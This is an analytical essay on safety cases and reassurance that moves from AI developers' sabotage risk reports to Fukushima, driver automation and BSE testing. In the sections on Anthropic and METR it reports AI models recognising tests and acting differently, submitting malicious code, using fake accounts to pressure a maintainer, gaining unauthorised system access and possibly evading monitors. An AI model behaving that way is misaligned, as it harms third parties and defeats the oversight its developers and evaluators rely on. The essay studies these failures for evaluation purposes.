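Readers can also look for possibilities the argument overlooks, such as a pharmacist changing a right dose to a wrong one. A false assumption can undermine the case even if every reported figure is accurate. For example, the program's own mistakes might look more plausible than the planted ones, and pharmacists might miss 1 in 10 of the program's mistakes as a result. If the program gets 1 dose in 500 wrong, 1 prescription in 5,000 would reach a patient with a wrong dose, which is 20 times the claimed limit.

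In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published something close to a safety case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, asked whether the models might act on their own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code for a future model to exploit. They also relied on three general claims:

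1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each claim separately on its reasoning, the information provided and whether METR agreed. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised some of the support. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign that it was unreliable, but METR thought this was barely any evidence about how well it could do complex tasks. METR also thought the model might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to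 read.

METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the argument depended on. It published the questions but couldn't publish the answers, so on those points the public has to trust both Anthropic's answers and METR's reading of them.

### An aircraft that people assumed was safe

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaping fuel had probably met a very hot pipe, and that a careful safety case would have identified this danger in time.

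According to the Review, the people preparing the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise. QinetiQ, the defence company that was supposed to give independent advice, supported the result without checking it properly.

People who assume an aircraft is safe before they write its safety case will probably write much the same document if the aircraft is dangerous. Such a safety case is almost no evidence of safety under the likelihood-ratio test, however many hazards it lists. It can still persuade the people who approve it that someone must have checked whether the aircraft is safe.

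Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather they look for ways the system could cause an accident. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", which would at least remind the people writing them to look for risks.

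Defenders of safety cases accept that authors can be biased and propose ways to counteract it. One is independent challenge, where people who don't benefit from approval try to break the argument. Another is to include counter-arguments in the safety case. For example, a hospital that claims its pharmacists catch 199 of every 200 wrong doses would also write that they may stop checking carefully after months without finding one. It could test this by planting wrong doses in ordinary shifts without warning the pharmacists. If it hasn't, readers can see that the objection is still unanswered.

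Both remedies can also become formalities. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and authors who choose their own counter-arguments can choose easy ones. A reviewer's objections are more reassuring if they lead to changes. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in between.

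### A conclusion better than its support

By August 2026 Anthropic had much more capable models to assess. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. The report includes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developer intends. The first claim, on which several others depend, is that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining Anthropic's oversight. If that is right, Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment, so the fact that it hasn't seen any is reassuring, but that fact is much less informative if the claim is wrong.

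Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

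These judgements are compatible, because a conclusion can be right even if its support is weak. Doctors might trust an excellent diagnostic program because it has a soothing voice, for example. But an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if it could, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it could. The risk is 1 in 100,000. If its successor has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to cause one, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000, although nobody has learned anything new about either model's goals. To keep the risk at its old level, the developer would need evidence that the chance of such goals had fallen from 10% to 0.1%, which is the kind of evidence METR found lacking.

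Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than someone who read only the public version would have concluded.

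Something similar happened with the part of the August report about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for concern was a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, and the public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that figure but gave readers little idea how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

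METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had also objected that the previous report, from February 2026, did not adequately support a "very low" rating of the same risk.

Words like "low" make such disputes hard to settle. If a hospital claims that 1 prescription in 100,000 contains a wrong dose, anyone who finds a ward where the rate is 1 in 5,000 has refuted it. It is much less clear what would refute a claim that the rate is "low". Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that AI companies' statements about losing control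 of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

### Safety benchmarks that measure ability

Developers often support their safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A model's score on a safety benchmark can rise because the model has become more capable overall. For example, a test of whether a chatbot repeats common myths is partly a test of general knowledge.

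Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely models' results on safety benchmarks followed an overall score for general ability, based on tests of subjects such as maths and reasoning. Results on many of the safety benchmarks, but not all, followed that score closely. The researchers warned that developers could use benchmarks that do so to present gains in general ability as progress on safety.

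A reader can partly correct for this by comparing a model with others of similar ability. Suppose a new model scores 75% on an honesty benchmark, up from its predecessor's 60%. If equally capable models average 76%, the 15-point improvement is about what greater ability alone would have produced, so it is not evidence that the developer has found a better way to make models honest.

General ability can make a system safer for some uses. A medical chatbot that knows more pharmacology, for example, will give fewer wrong doses. But greater ability doesn't imply greater safety for harms that a model could cause deliberately, or help someone else cause, because a more capable model can do more damage. For these harms, a model's safety score and its danger can rise together.

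By 2026, developers had other problems with benchmarks. Cotra points out that companies publish results on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests. Similarly, an examiner can't tell from full marks alone whether a student understands the subject or has only practised on last year's exam.

Some tests have also become too easy. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to show that a model can't yet do something, such as carry out a research project alone. Once models succeed at nearly every task, the tests can't show how far a model's abilities exceed what they measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point. Anthropic still rated that danger "low", but with less confidence.

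### Models that suspect a test

AI models can recognise tests, so their behaviour in a test may not represent how they behave elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models for developers before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment.

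A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. But suppose a model misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in about 2% of tests and 45% of real tasks. A tester who assumed that the two rates were the same would underestimate the problem by a factor of more than 20, and running more tests of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

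Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Newer Claude models behaved better in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this improvement came from better training or from the models recognising that they were being tested. Either could produce the same better score, but only better training would make the models safer outside a test.

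A model can also behave worse because it suspects a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a system it would otherwise have left alone. Testers therefore can't just lower the test score on the assumption that models behave somewhat worse in real use.

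Developers can instead study how models behave in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. They often have another AI model monitor its actions and the reasoning text it writes before acting. This monitoring is also becoming harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent and found that many were weakening in new models, some faster than they had expected. Claims that a model can't hide its misbehaviour, like those in both of Anthropic's reports, need new evidence each time the developer releases a more capable model.

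Monitoring also depends on which transcripts people search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the four break-ins. It did not discover until August, while collecting material for METR, that it had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The larger search is much better evidence than the first, but it also relied on a Claude model to recognise what Claude models had done wrong.

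### Why publish a report with weak support?

Anthropic found the fourth break-in only because METR needed the transcripts, which is one reason to let outsiders challenge a developer's claims. A private safety case might have contained the same claims, but fewer people could have noticed a missing assumption or asked for the underlying data.

A published verdict also commits the developer to a claim that people can compare with later events. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, about 133 million exchanges. Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* how Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict. Because the earlier verdict was public, readers could see that the company had been too confident, and they now have a reason to discount the next "very low" rating it publishes.

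Such disclosures changed the opinion of at least one critic, Zvi Mowshowitz. He had doubted the value of these reports, but in a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report* he credited this one with alarming admissions that Anthropic didn't have to make. Among other things, Anthropic admitted that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had operated without monitoring or restrictions. Admissions like these make a report more credible, because a developer that wanted only to reassure people would have left them out, but they make the models safer only if someone fixes the problems.

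Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that developers can't publish all their evidence, because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic wants such evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding shares in the company they evaluate.

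This arrangement makes the reviewer better informed without necessarily giving the public better information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered, but Brinsa quotes it as acknowledging that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

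Cotra thinks outsiders should only have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, and should see enough evidence to reach their own conclusions about the rest. That evidence would also help them tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Publishing this evidence would help companies copy each other's safety methods, which is difficult in private because competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing details. It would also let scientists who gain little from faster AI development help set standards.

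People disagree about what evaluators should do with their access. Apollo Research is an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Cotra worries about starting from those claims, because they are vague and no company's public claims cover every important question. Cotra would instead have evaluators form their own hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence for or against them.

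Apollo Research's approach would work well for the hospital, whose claim is a number that an inspector can check. Cotra's suits current AI better, at least until developers make claims that precise. A developer could start by following METR's 2025 suggestion to specify which evidence would change its conclusion if it turned out differently. For instance, Anthropic might commit in advance to withdrawing a "low" rating if a model got a certain number of planted acts of sabotage past its monitors. An evaluator could then run that test, and readers would know before seeing the result how it should affect their confidence.

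## How reassurance can make a system less safe

A developer can commit in advance to withdrawing a "low" risk rating only if it can withstand the consequences of admitting that the rating was wrong. Japan's nuclear industry had made such an admission very damaging by telling the public for decades that its plants were absolutely safe. This claim, now known in Japan as the safety myth (*anzen shinwa*), made the plants harder to improve.

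Reassurance can raise the risk only by changing what people do, since it doesn't alter the machine. Operators may put off improvements, users may check less, and both may spend time and money on looking safe.

### When an improvement looks like an admission

The Japanese public needed a lot of reassurance about nuclear power after two atomic bombings. Maciejewska (2020), in *Security in Contemporary Japan*, describes how Matsutarō Shōriki promoted nuclear power in his newspaper, the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, and at a 1956 event in Hiroshima that drew over 100,000 people in three weeks. Japanese scientists later played down the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl by saying that Japan had better expertise and technology.

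A promise of absolute safety can discourage improvement in four steps:

1. An operator wins public acceptance by promising that its plant is absolutely safe.
2. Any major new safety measure then suggests that the plant wasn't absolutely safe before.
3. Opponents can use this to sue the operator or demand a shutdown.
4. The operator therefore puts off measures that would have been worth their cost.

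Suppose upgrading a plant costs $10 million and would prevent accident losses of $30 million on average, while a shutdown would cost $200 million. If the operator has always admitted some risk, the upgrade might have only a 2% chance of triggering a shutdown. Its expected cost is then $14 million, so the operator goes ahead. If the operator has promised absolute safety, the chance might be 20%. The expected cost is then $50 million, so the operator doesn't upgrade.

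On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). It found that the regulator and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator had also told power companies that they didn't need to plan for a blackout because one was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification for not planning for one.

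NAIIC traced this inaction partly to earlier reassurance. Regulators and power companies had insisted that "the safety of nuclear power is guaranteed", so they shared an interest in avoiding lawsuits and safety shutdowns. The regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* quotes similar testimony from Haruki Madarame, who chaired the separate Nuclear Safety Commission. Madarame told the Diet that while other countries' standards improved, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them.

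In slides about reforming its nuclear division, TEPCO (2012) said it had taken no further measures against severe accidents after 2002. It had worried that new measures would make people living near its plants think something was wrong with the plants, and would strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. It also feared lawsuits if it admitted that the measures were necessary, and a shutdown until they were in place.

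The company also feared that disclosing its tsunami research would lead to an immediate shutdown. One trial calculation had given a tsunami height of 15.7 metres, but the company relied on an estimate of 5.7 metres. In 2011 the water reached about 14 metres.

These admissions are fairly credible, since a company facing enormous compensation claims had little to gain by inventing them. But they also shift some of the blame to anxious neighbours and campaigners. TEPCO listed six underlying reasons for its lack of severe-accident measures, including managers' belief that such accidents were very unlikely in Japan. It didn't rank them and said it still had to analyse them further. By the company's account, fear of undermining its own reassurance contributed to the lack of preparation, but nobody can say how much.

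If an AI developer tells customers that its chatbot can't give dangerous advice and later adds a filter, the developer will have to explain why the chatbot suddenly needs one. If it had called the risk "low" instead, it could add the filter without contradicting itself.

### Did the industry believe its own promise?

Investigators and historians disagree about how the myth worked. A government-appointed panel concluded that power companies and officials failed to see the danger because they were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety", according to Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*. A private inquiry called the myth the underlying cause. An article about that inquiry in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the industry created the myth to win over the public, then came to believe it.

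NAIIC put more emphasis on self-interest, and its evidence about the 2006 warnings suggests that at least some people knew the plants were less safe than claimed. Kingston points to both the power of the idea and the vested interests of bureaucrats and businesses. Penney's *Nuclear Nationalism and Fukushima* (2012) connects faith in the plants with national pride in Japanese technology. Fukazawa's *The Japanese Myth of Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2011) treats the myth as an inevitable product of a government policy of building one plant after another.

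The right remedy depends on what managers believed. Those who sincerely believed in absolute safety needed better evidence, while those who knew about the danger needed a way to admit it without losing the plant. TEPCO's slides suggest it had both problems. The employee who assessed the tsunami risk thought the 5.7-metre estimate was cautious because it was nearly double the highest tsunami in the historical record, while others feared what would happen if the studies became public.

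People also disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the disaster. NAIIC thought so, and Penney points to many warnings from scientists, activists and international bodies. But Suzuki (2026) reports in *Creating the “shape of this country”* that a Japanese court found TEPCO's managers not criminally liable, on the grounds that they could not have predicted such a huge tsunami. Hindsight makes this hard to judge fairly, because people forget the warnings that didn't come true.

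Not all scholars agree that the myth ended in 2011. Maciejewska argues that it survived in Prime Minister Shinzō Abe's assurances that the situation was "under control". Suzuki thinks Japan's strict new regulations have created another version of it. The regulator sets "homework", and a company that completes it can call its plant safe, so neither has much reason to look for hazards the homework leaves out. Some of this criticism comes from interviews with power company executives, who would benefit from looser rules, but the problem would exist even if every rule were sensible.

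False reassurance can also fail to reassure in the long run. According to *A Pivotal Year*, an essay on the crises Japan faced in 1995, the nuclear industry's insistence on the safety myth provoked the extreme public reaction against nuclear power after Fukushima.

### Users who check less

An AI system can become more accurate while the people who use it end up acting on more errors. In this invented example, a company halves a chatbot's error rate and advertises the improvement, and users become half as likely to catch each error:

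| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per 10,000 answers | 400 (4%) | 200 (2%) |
| Share of errors that users catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 320 | 80 |
| Errors not caught | 80 (0.8%) | 120 (1.2%) |

The general formula is:

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share caught)

Users in the example would have been better off after the improvement if they had still caught more than 60% of the errors. If they had caught less than half before, the improvement would have helped them even if they then stopped checking. For instance, users who caught 40% of the original errors would have missed errors in 2.4% of answers, while the improved chatbot makes errors in only 2%. Less checking is therefore more dangerous in a hospital with careful pharmacists than in an app whose users already checked little.

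People may check a system less for two reasons. One is complacency, where they fail to watch it because they don't expect it to go wrong. The other is offsetting behaviour, where they give up some of the extra safety to do something else, such as drive faster or read messages. Offsetting can be a reasonable choice for the user, but it may put other people at risk.

### What driver assistance shows

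Partially automated cars are a good place to look for both effects. They steer and control their speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) investigation of two night-time crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise system.

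In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph while its driver was distracted by the Ford's touchscreen. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit a stopped car at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Its driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Moments before each crash, another driver had swerved around the stopped vehicles, although one of those drivers then lost control and hit a barrier. The three people who died were all drivers of the stationary cars. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

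The NTSB identified overreliance on the automation in both cases. Ford's cars use a camera to check that drivers are paying attention, but a brief glance at the road reset the warning timer. The camera system also couldn't distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Drivers who hear no warning may assume they are paying enough attention.

Crash investigations can't establish whether a system does more good than harm, because they don't cover the crashes it prevented. Impaired drivers also hit stationary cars when driving without automation. And people sometimes wrongly blame the software. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's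 self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

Comparing crash rates is a better test of safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared BMW and Nissan cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. It found little evidence that the automation prevented crashes (IIHS, 2024), and its president called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The cars were between five and 11 years old, and newer systems may do better.

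This result means that drivers who felt safer with the system on had no good reason to. It doesn't prove that inattention cancelled out a safety benefit, because the automation may not have had one.

Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, does reduce crashes, so any loss of vigilance has been too small to cancel the benefit. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* attributes the reduction partly to drivers leaving the system on, since it is unobtrusive in normal driving. The system also does none of the routine driving, which probably helps because it gives drivers little reason to look away.

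Studies that record drivers on ordinary trips show more directly how their behaviour changes. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement over a month of using Volvo's Pilot Assist. Disengaged drivers don't necessarily miss hazards, but if the share of hazards that drivers missed also doubled, the system would have to handle half of all hazards by itself to keep drivers as safe as before.

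IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* covers another month-long study of the same Volvo system. Malay Mail (2024) reports that its 29 volunteers were distracted 30% of the time. Some became more distracted as they got used to the system, which looks like complacency. Others were more distracted from the start, before they had much experience of its reliability, which looks more like offsetting behaviour. In a related study, many Tesla drivers learned the timing of the car's attention reminders, so they could meet the system's requirements without watching the road much.

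Some partial automation systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver help with the steering. Drivers used to the second kind were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). They may have chosen those cars because they liked steering, but the finding suggests that a company can make driving easier without leaving the driver idle.

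A name can also affect how attentive drivers think they need to be. Tesla called its software Full Self-Driving, even though drivers had to be ready to take over at any time. Condon reports that Tesla added "(Supervised)" after complaints that the name was misleading. The new name at least makes it clear that drivers have to supervise the software, though it doesn't improve the software itself.

### Supervising other kinds of AI

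People also miss AI's errors when they use it for other tasks. In an experiment by Møller and colleagues, a deceptive assistant misled many people without making them less confident. Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

People who hardly check an AI's answers can still do better with it than without it. Among Møller and colleagues' participants who hadn't watched the relevant part of a video, a helpful assistant raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points, and a deceptive one lowered it by about 30. An assistant that was helpful nine times out of ten should therefore raise their accuracy by about 25 points (0.9 × 31 − 0.1 × 30). In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people with an AI's help also did better than people working alone, although they didn't catch all its mistakes.

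These results support using an accurate assistant for everyday questions, but they are less reassuring about rare, serious errors. Suppose an employee reviews 50 of an AI agent's actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. The employee will see a harmful action about once every 200 working days, and so will get almost no practice at recognising one. None of the experiments followed people for months as a system improved, so they don't show how quickly the employee would stop reading the actions before clicking "approve".

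### Informed readiness

The panel that advised MEXT on safety policy in 2003 warned against too much anshin (felt security), because people who feel completely secure become careless and are in more danger when something goes wrong. In its view, people have achieved anshin when they understand safety well and stay mentally prepared for an emergency. It also pointed out that careless individuals can undo the safety of a well-designed system. The panel reached these views through discussion and did not test them, but the later studies of drivers support its worry about carelessness.

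Few people near Fukushima Daiichi had the readiness the panel described. In NAIIC's survey of evacuees, which drew 10,633 replies, fewer than 15% of respondents had received evacuation training for a nuclear accident, and fewer than 10% had been told that one was possible. About half the residents of the town of Namie first fled to places with high radiation. Training alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the government was slow to publish its radiation measurements, but people who knew that an accident was possible might have asked sooner where it was safe to go.

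People can stay ready without constantly worrying. Airline pilots practise for engine failures without expecting one on every flight. Planting wrong doses during ordinary shifts would test a hospital's pharmacists and keep them in practice. Pharmacists who missed one might feel less secure, but their patients would be safer.

### Money and attention

Every hour or dollar an organisation spends on reassurance is one it can't spend on lowering risk. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One would prevent 50 deaths from a hazard that few people worry about, and the other 5 from a hazard that frightens everyone. If it chooses the second to calm people, 45 more people will die than if it had chosen the first.

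The MEXT panel's own advice could lead to such a choice. The panel recommended that the government consider how much a measure would relieve public anxiety when deciding which problems to tackle first. This was only one of several criteria, along with whether a risk exceeded the level society accepts, and the panel didn't say how much weight to give each.

TEPCO's managers seem to have paid more attention to public confidence than to danger. According to NAIIC, when they met to discuss the risks to nuclear power, they considered losing the public's trust and running the reactors less often, but never a severe accident. TEPCO explained that a different department handled nuclear safety. That may be true, but it means the people in charge of the company's risks weren't discussing the worst one.

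In December 2012 TEPCO acknowledged that it had long neglected to prepare for severe accidents. It had been "obsessed" with correcting minor faults to make its operating record look better, according to Claims Journal (2012). Fixing minor problems lowers risk a little, and a good record reassures people, so the company could easily have believed it was taking safety seriously. TEPCO also complained that its staff spent too much time producing documents to prove they had followed procedures, which left them less able to propose quick improvements.

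Paperwork can take time away from safety work at an AI company too, if the engineers who write a long risk report would otherwise be fixing the monitoring. But preparing evidence for outsiders can also reveal problems, as when Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in while collecting material for METR.

The evidence that reassurance diverts resources from safety is much weaker than the evidence that drivers stop paying attention. It comes mainly from one company, TEPCO, and partly from the company's own explanations after a disaster. Nobody has shown what TEPCO would have done with the time and money it could have saved. NAIIC found that its managers were cutting costs as nuclear power became less profitable, so they might not have spent the savings on safety. The trade-off is easier to examine when a government openly pays for reassurance, as Japan did when it tested every slaughtered cow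 for mad cow disease.

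## Public reassurance as a goal of policy

Japan found its first case of mad cow disease, or BSE, on 10 September 2001. BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle, and people can catch a form of it by eating infected tissue. That October the government began testing every cow slaughtered for food, whatever its age. It wanted to calm the public and revive beef sales, according to eFeedLink's *Japan drops mandatory blanket testing for BSE* (2005).

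The tests detected much less than most people thought. According to the Science Council's 2005 report, the agent that causes BSE takes years to build up in the brain, and the test can't detect small amounts of it. Infection typically becomes detectable when an animal is about four and a half years old, but around three-quarters of the cattle eaten in Japan were no older than 30 months. In Britain, 99.95% of detected cases were in cattle at least 30 months old.

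Suppose one young animal in 100,000 is infected, and the test detects 1% of infected animals of that age. A negative result then lowers the chance that the animal is infected from 10 in a million to 9.9 in a million, which gives a shopper almost no reason to feel safer.

Other measures gave most of the protection. The agent collects in the brain, the spinal cord and a few other tissues, so slaughterhouses removed them. The government also banned meat-and-bone feed, which spreads the disease between cattle.

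Officials had first planned to test only cattle aged 30 months or more, to learn how far BSE had spread. Farm cooperatives, consumer groups and the ruling party's BSE task force demanded tests for all cattle, arguing that selling tested and untested beef side by side would cause confusion. Many people also believed that a test would catch any infected animal. The health and agriculture ministers encouraged this belief by announcing that tests would reliably keep suspect animals out of the food supply, so people could eat beef with peace of mind. The panic slowly faded, but in the council's view a misunderstanding had produced this *anshin* (felt security).

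The council even denied that testing was a safety measure, which seems too strong. The whole carcass is removed after a positive test, which helps if a slaughterhouse has cut carelessly, and the results show whether the disease is spreading. In late 2003, two cattle aged only 21 and 23 months tested positive. But the government ran the programme for years without knowing how much it helped. Tsutsui and Kasuga (2006), in *Assessment of the impact of cattle testing strategies on human exposure*, noted that nobody had yet quantified the programme's effect on public health, and built a model to do so.

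### A cost of felt security

In October 2004 the government asked its Food Safety Commission whether it could stop testing the youngest cattle. The commission's expert committee met eight times. By March 2005 it had concluded that exempting cattle of 20 months or younger would not significantly increase the risk to consumers, as The Cattle Site's *Easing testing for BSE* (2005) reported.

Opinion at public meetings around the country was divided. According to the Food Safety Commission, supporters of testing every animal pointed to the many scientific uncertainties and feared that people would stop buying beef. Some participants also called for a fair and unbiased assessment. They had some reason to worry that trade talks had influenced the new threshold, because the United States was pressing Japan to reopen its market to American beef. Japan had closed it after the first American case of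 mad cow disease in December 2003, and at first demanded that the United States test every animal too.

On 1 August 2005 the central government stopped requiring tests for younger cattle. The Cattle Site's *Japan ends blanket testing for mad-cow disease* (2005) reported that all local governments had decided to keep testing them, and the central government paid for the test kits. The Science Council argued that if the commission had set the right safety standard, any testing beyond it had nothing to do with safety and was a cost of making people feel secure.

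The central government's payments ended in July 2008, according to The Cattle Site's *Japan Continues BSE Testing For all Cattle* (2008), and the prefectures still went on testing. They had a commercial reason to. Suppose two prefectures sell beef, testing costs each of them $1 million a year, and a prefecture that stops alone loses $5 million of sales to the other. Their yearly gains or losses would be:

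| | Prefecture B tests | Prefecture B stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefecture A tests | A: −$1m, B: −$1m | A: +$4m, B: −$5m |
| Prefecture A stops | A: −$5m, B: +$4m | A: $0, B: $0 |

Each prefecture does better by testing, whatever the other does, but both would save money if they stopped together. The council made a similar point when it described continued testing as a way to make local beef stand out by selling peace of mind.

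The end of the testing fits this explanation. The Food Safety Commission of Japan's *Consideration of risk variations in Japan derived from the proposed revisions* (2013) assessed a further rise in the testing age, and the central government then asked local governments to all stop testing younger cattle at the same time. They did so in July 2013, and the panic of 2001 did not return. Some of the demand for reassurance may therefore have come from sellers afraid to be first, rather than from shoppers.

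### The fish market at Toyosu

Tokyo had planned to move its Tsukiji fish market to Toyosu in November 2016. A gasworks had left benzene and other poisons in the soil at Toyosu, and the city had promised to clean the groundwater there to drinking-water standards, though nobody at the market would drink it or wash fish in it.

Governor Yuriko Koike postponed the move that August. The public then learned of hollow basements under the main buildings, where the city had claimed to have laid clean soil. In January 2017 the city published test results showing benzene in the groundwater at up to 79 times the standard. Its expert advisers still considered the market safe to use, because concrete separated it from the soil. Critics accused Koike of putting anshin ahead of *anzen* (safety). Koike apologised for the broken promise, ordered more work on the basements, and opened the market in October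 2018.

The experts' answer addressed only one of two worries. The concrete could reassure people who feared that benzene would reach the fish, but a benzene measurement couldn't resolve the distrust of people who had stopped believing the city. They had good reason for it, since the city had misdescribed its own building. The city had also made its position harder by promising more than safety required. If it had promised only that the air and the fish would be safe, the groundwater result would not have contradicted its promise.

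### The case for buying peace of mind

In *Trouble in Happyville* (1992), the economist Paul Portney imagines a town where everyone believes that a natural substance in the water causes cancer, and each resident would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. Ten leading experts find the substance harmless. The town's environmental director has explained this clearly and often, but the residents distrust officials and are still frightened. Portney asks whether the director should build the treatment plant.

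One argument for building the plant, even though it would prevent no cancer, is that fear is itself a harm. Governments pay for parks and concert halls because people enjoy them, so they could also pay to relieve distress. That relief can be cheap. If a BSE test costs $40 and a carcass provides 2,000 servings, testing adds 2 cents to each serving. Even if only one diner in ten was worried, testing would be worth the money if those diners valued their relief at 20 cents or more per serving.

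Fear also changes what people do. When shoppers abandon a safe food, farmers and shops can go bankrupt. Terrorists rely on the same effect. The Science Council observed that after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, people in Japan often suspected that spilled white powder was anthrax, even though there had been no attacks there. Calming people in such a case denies the attackers part of what they wanted.

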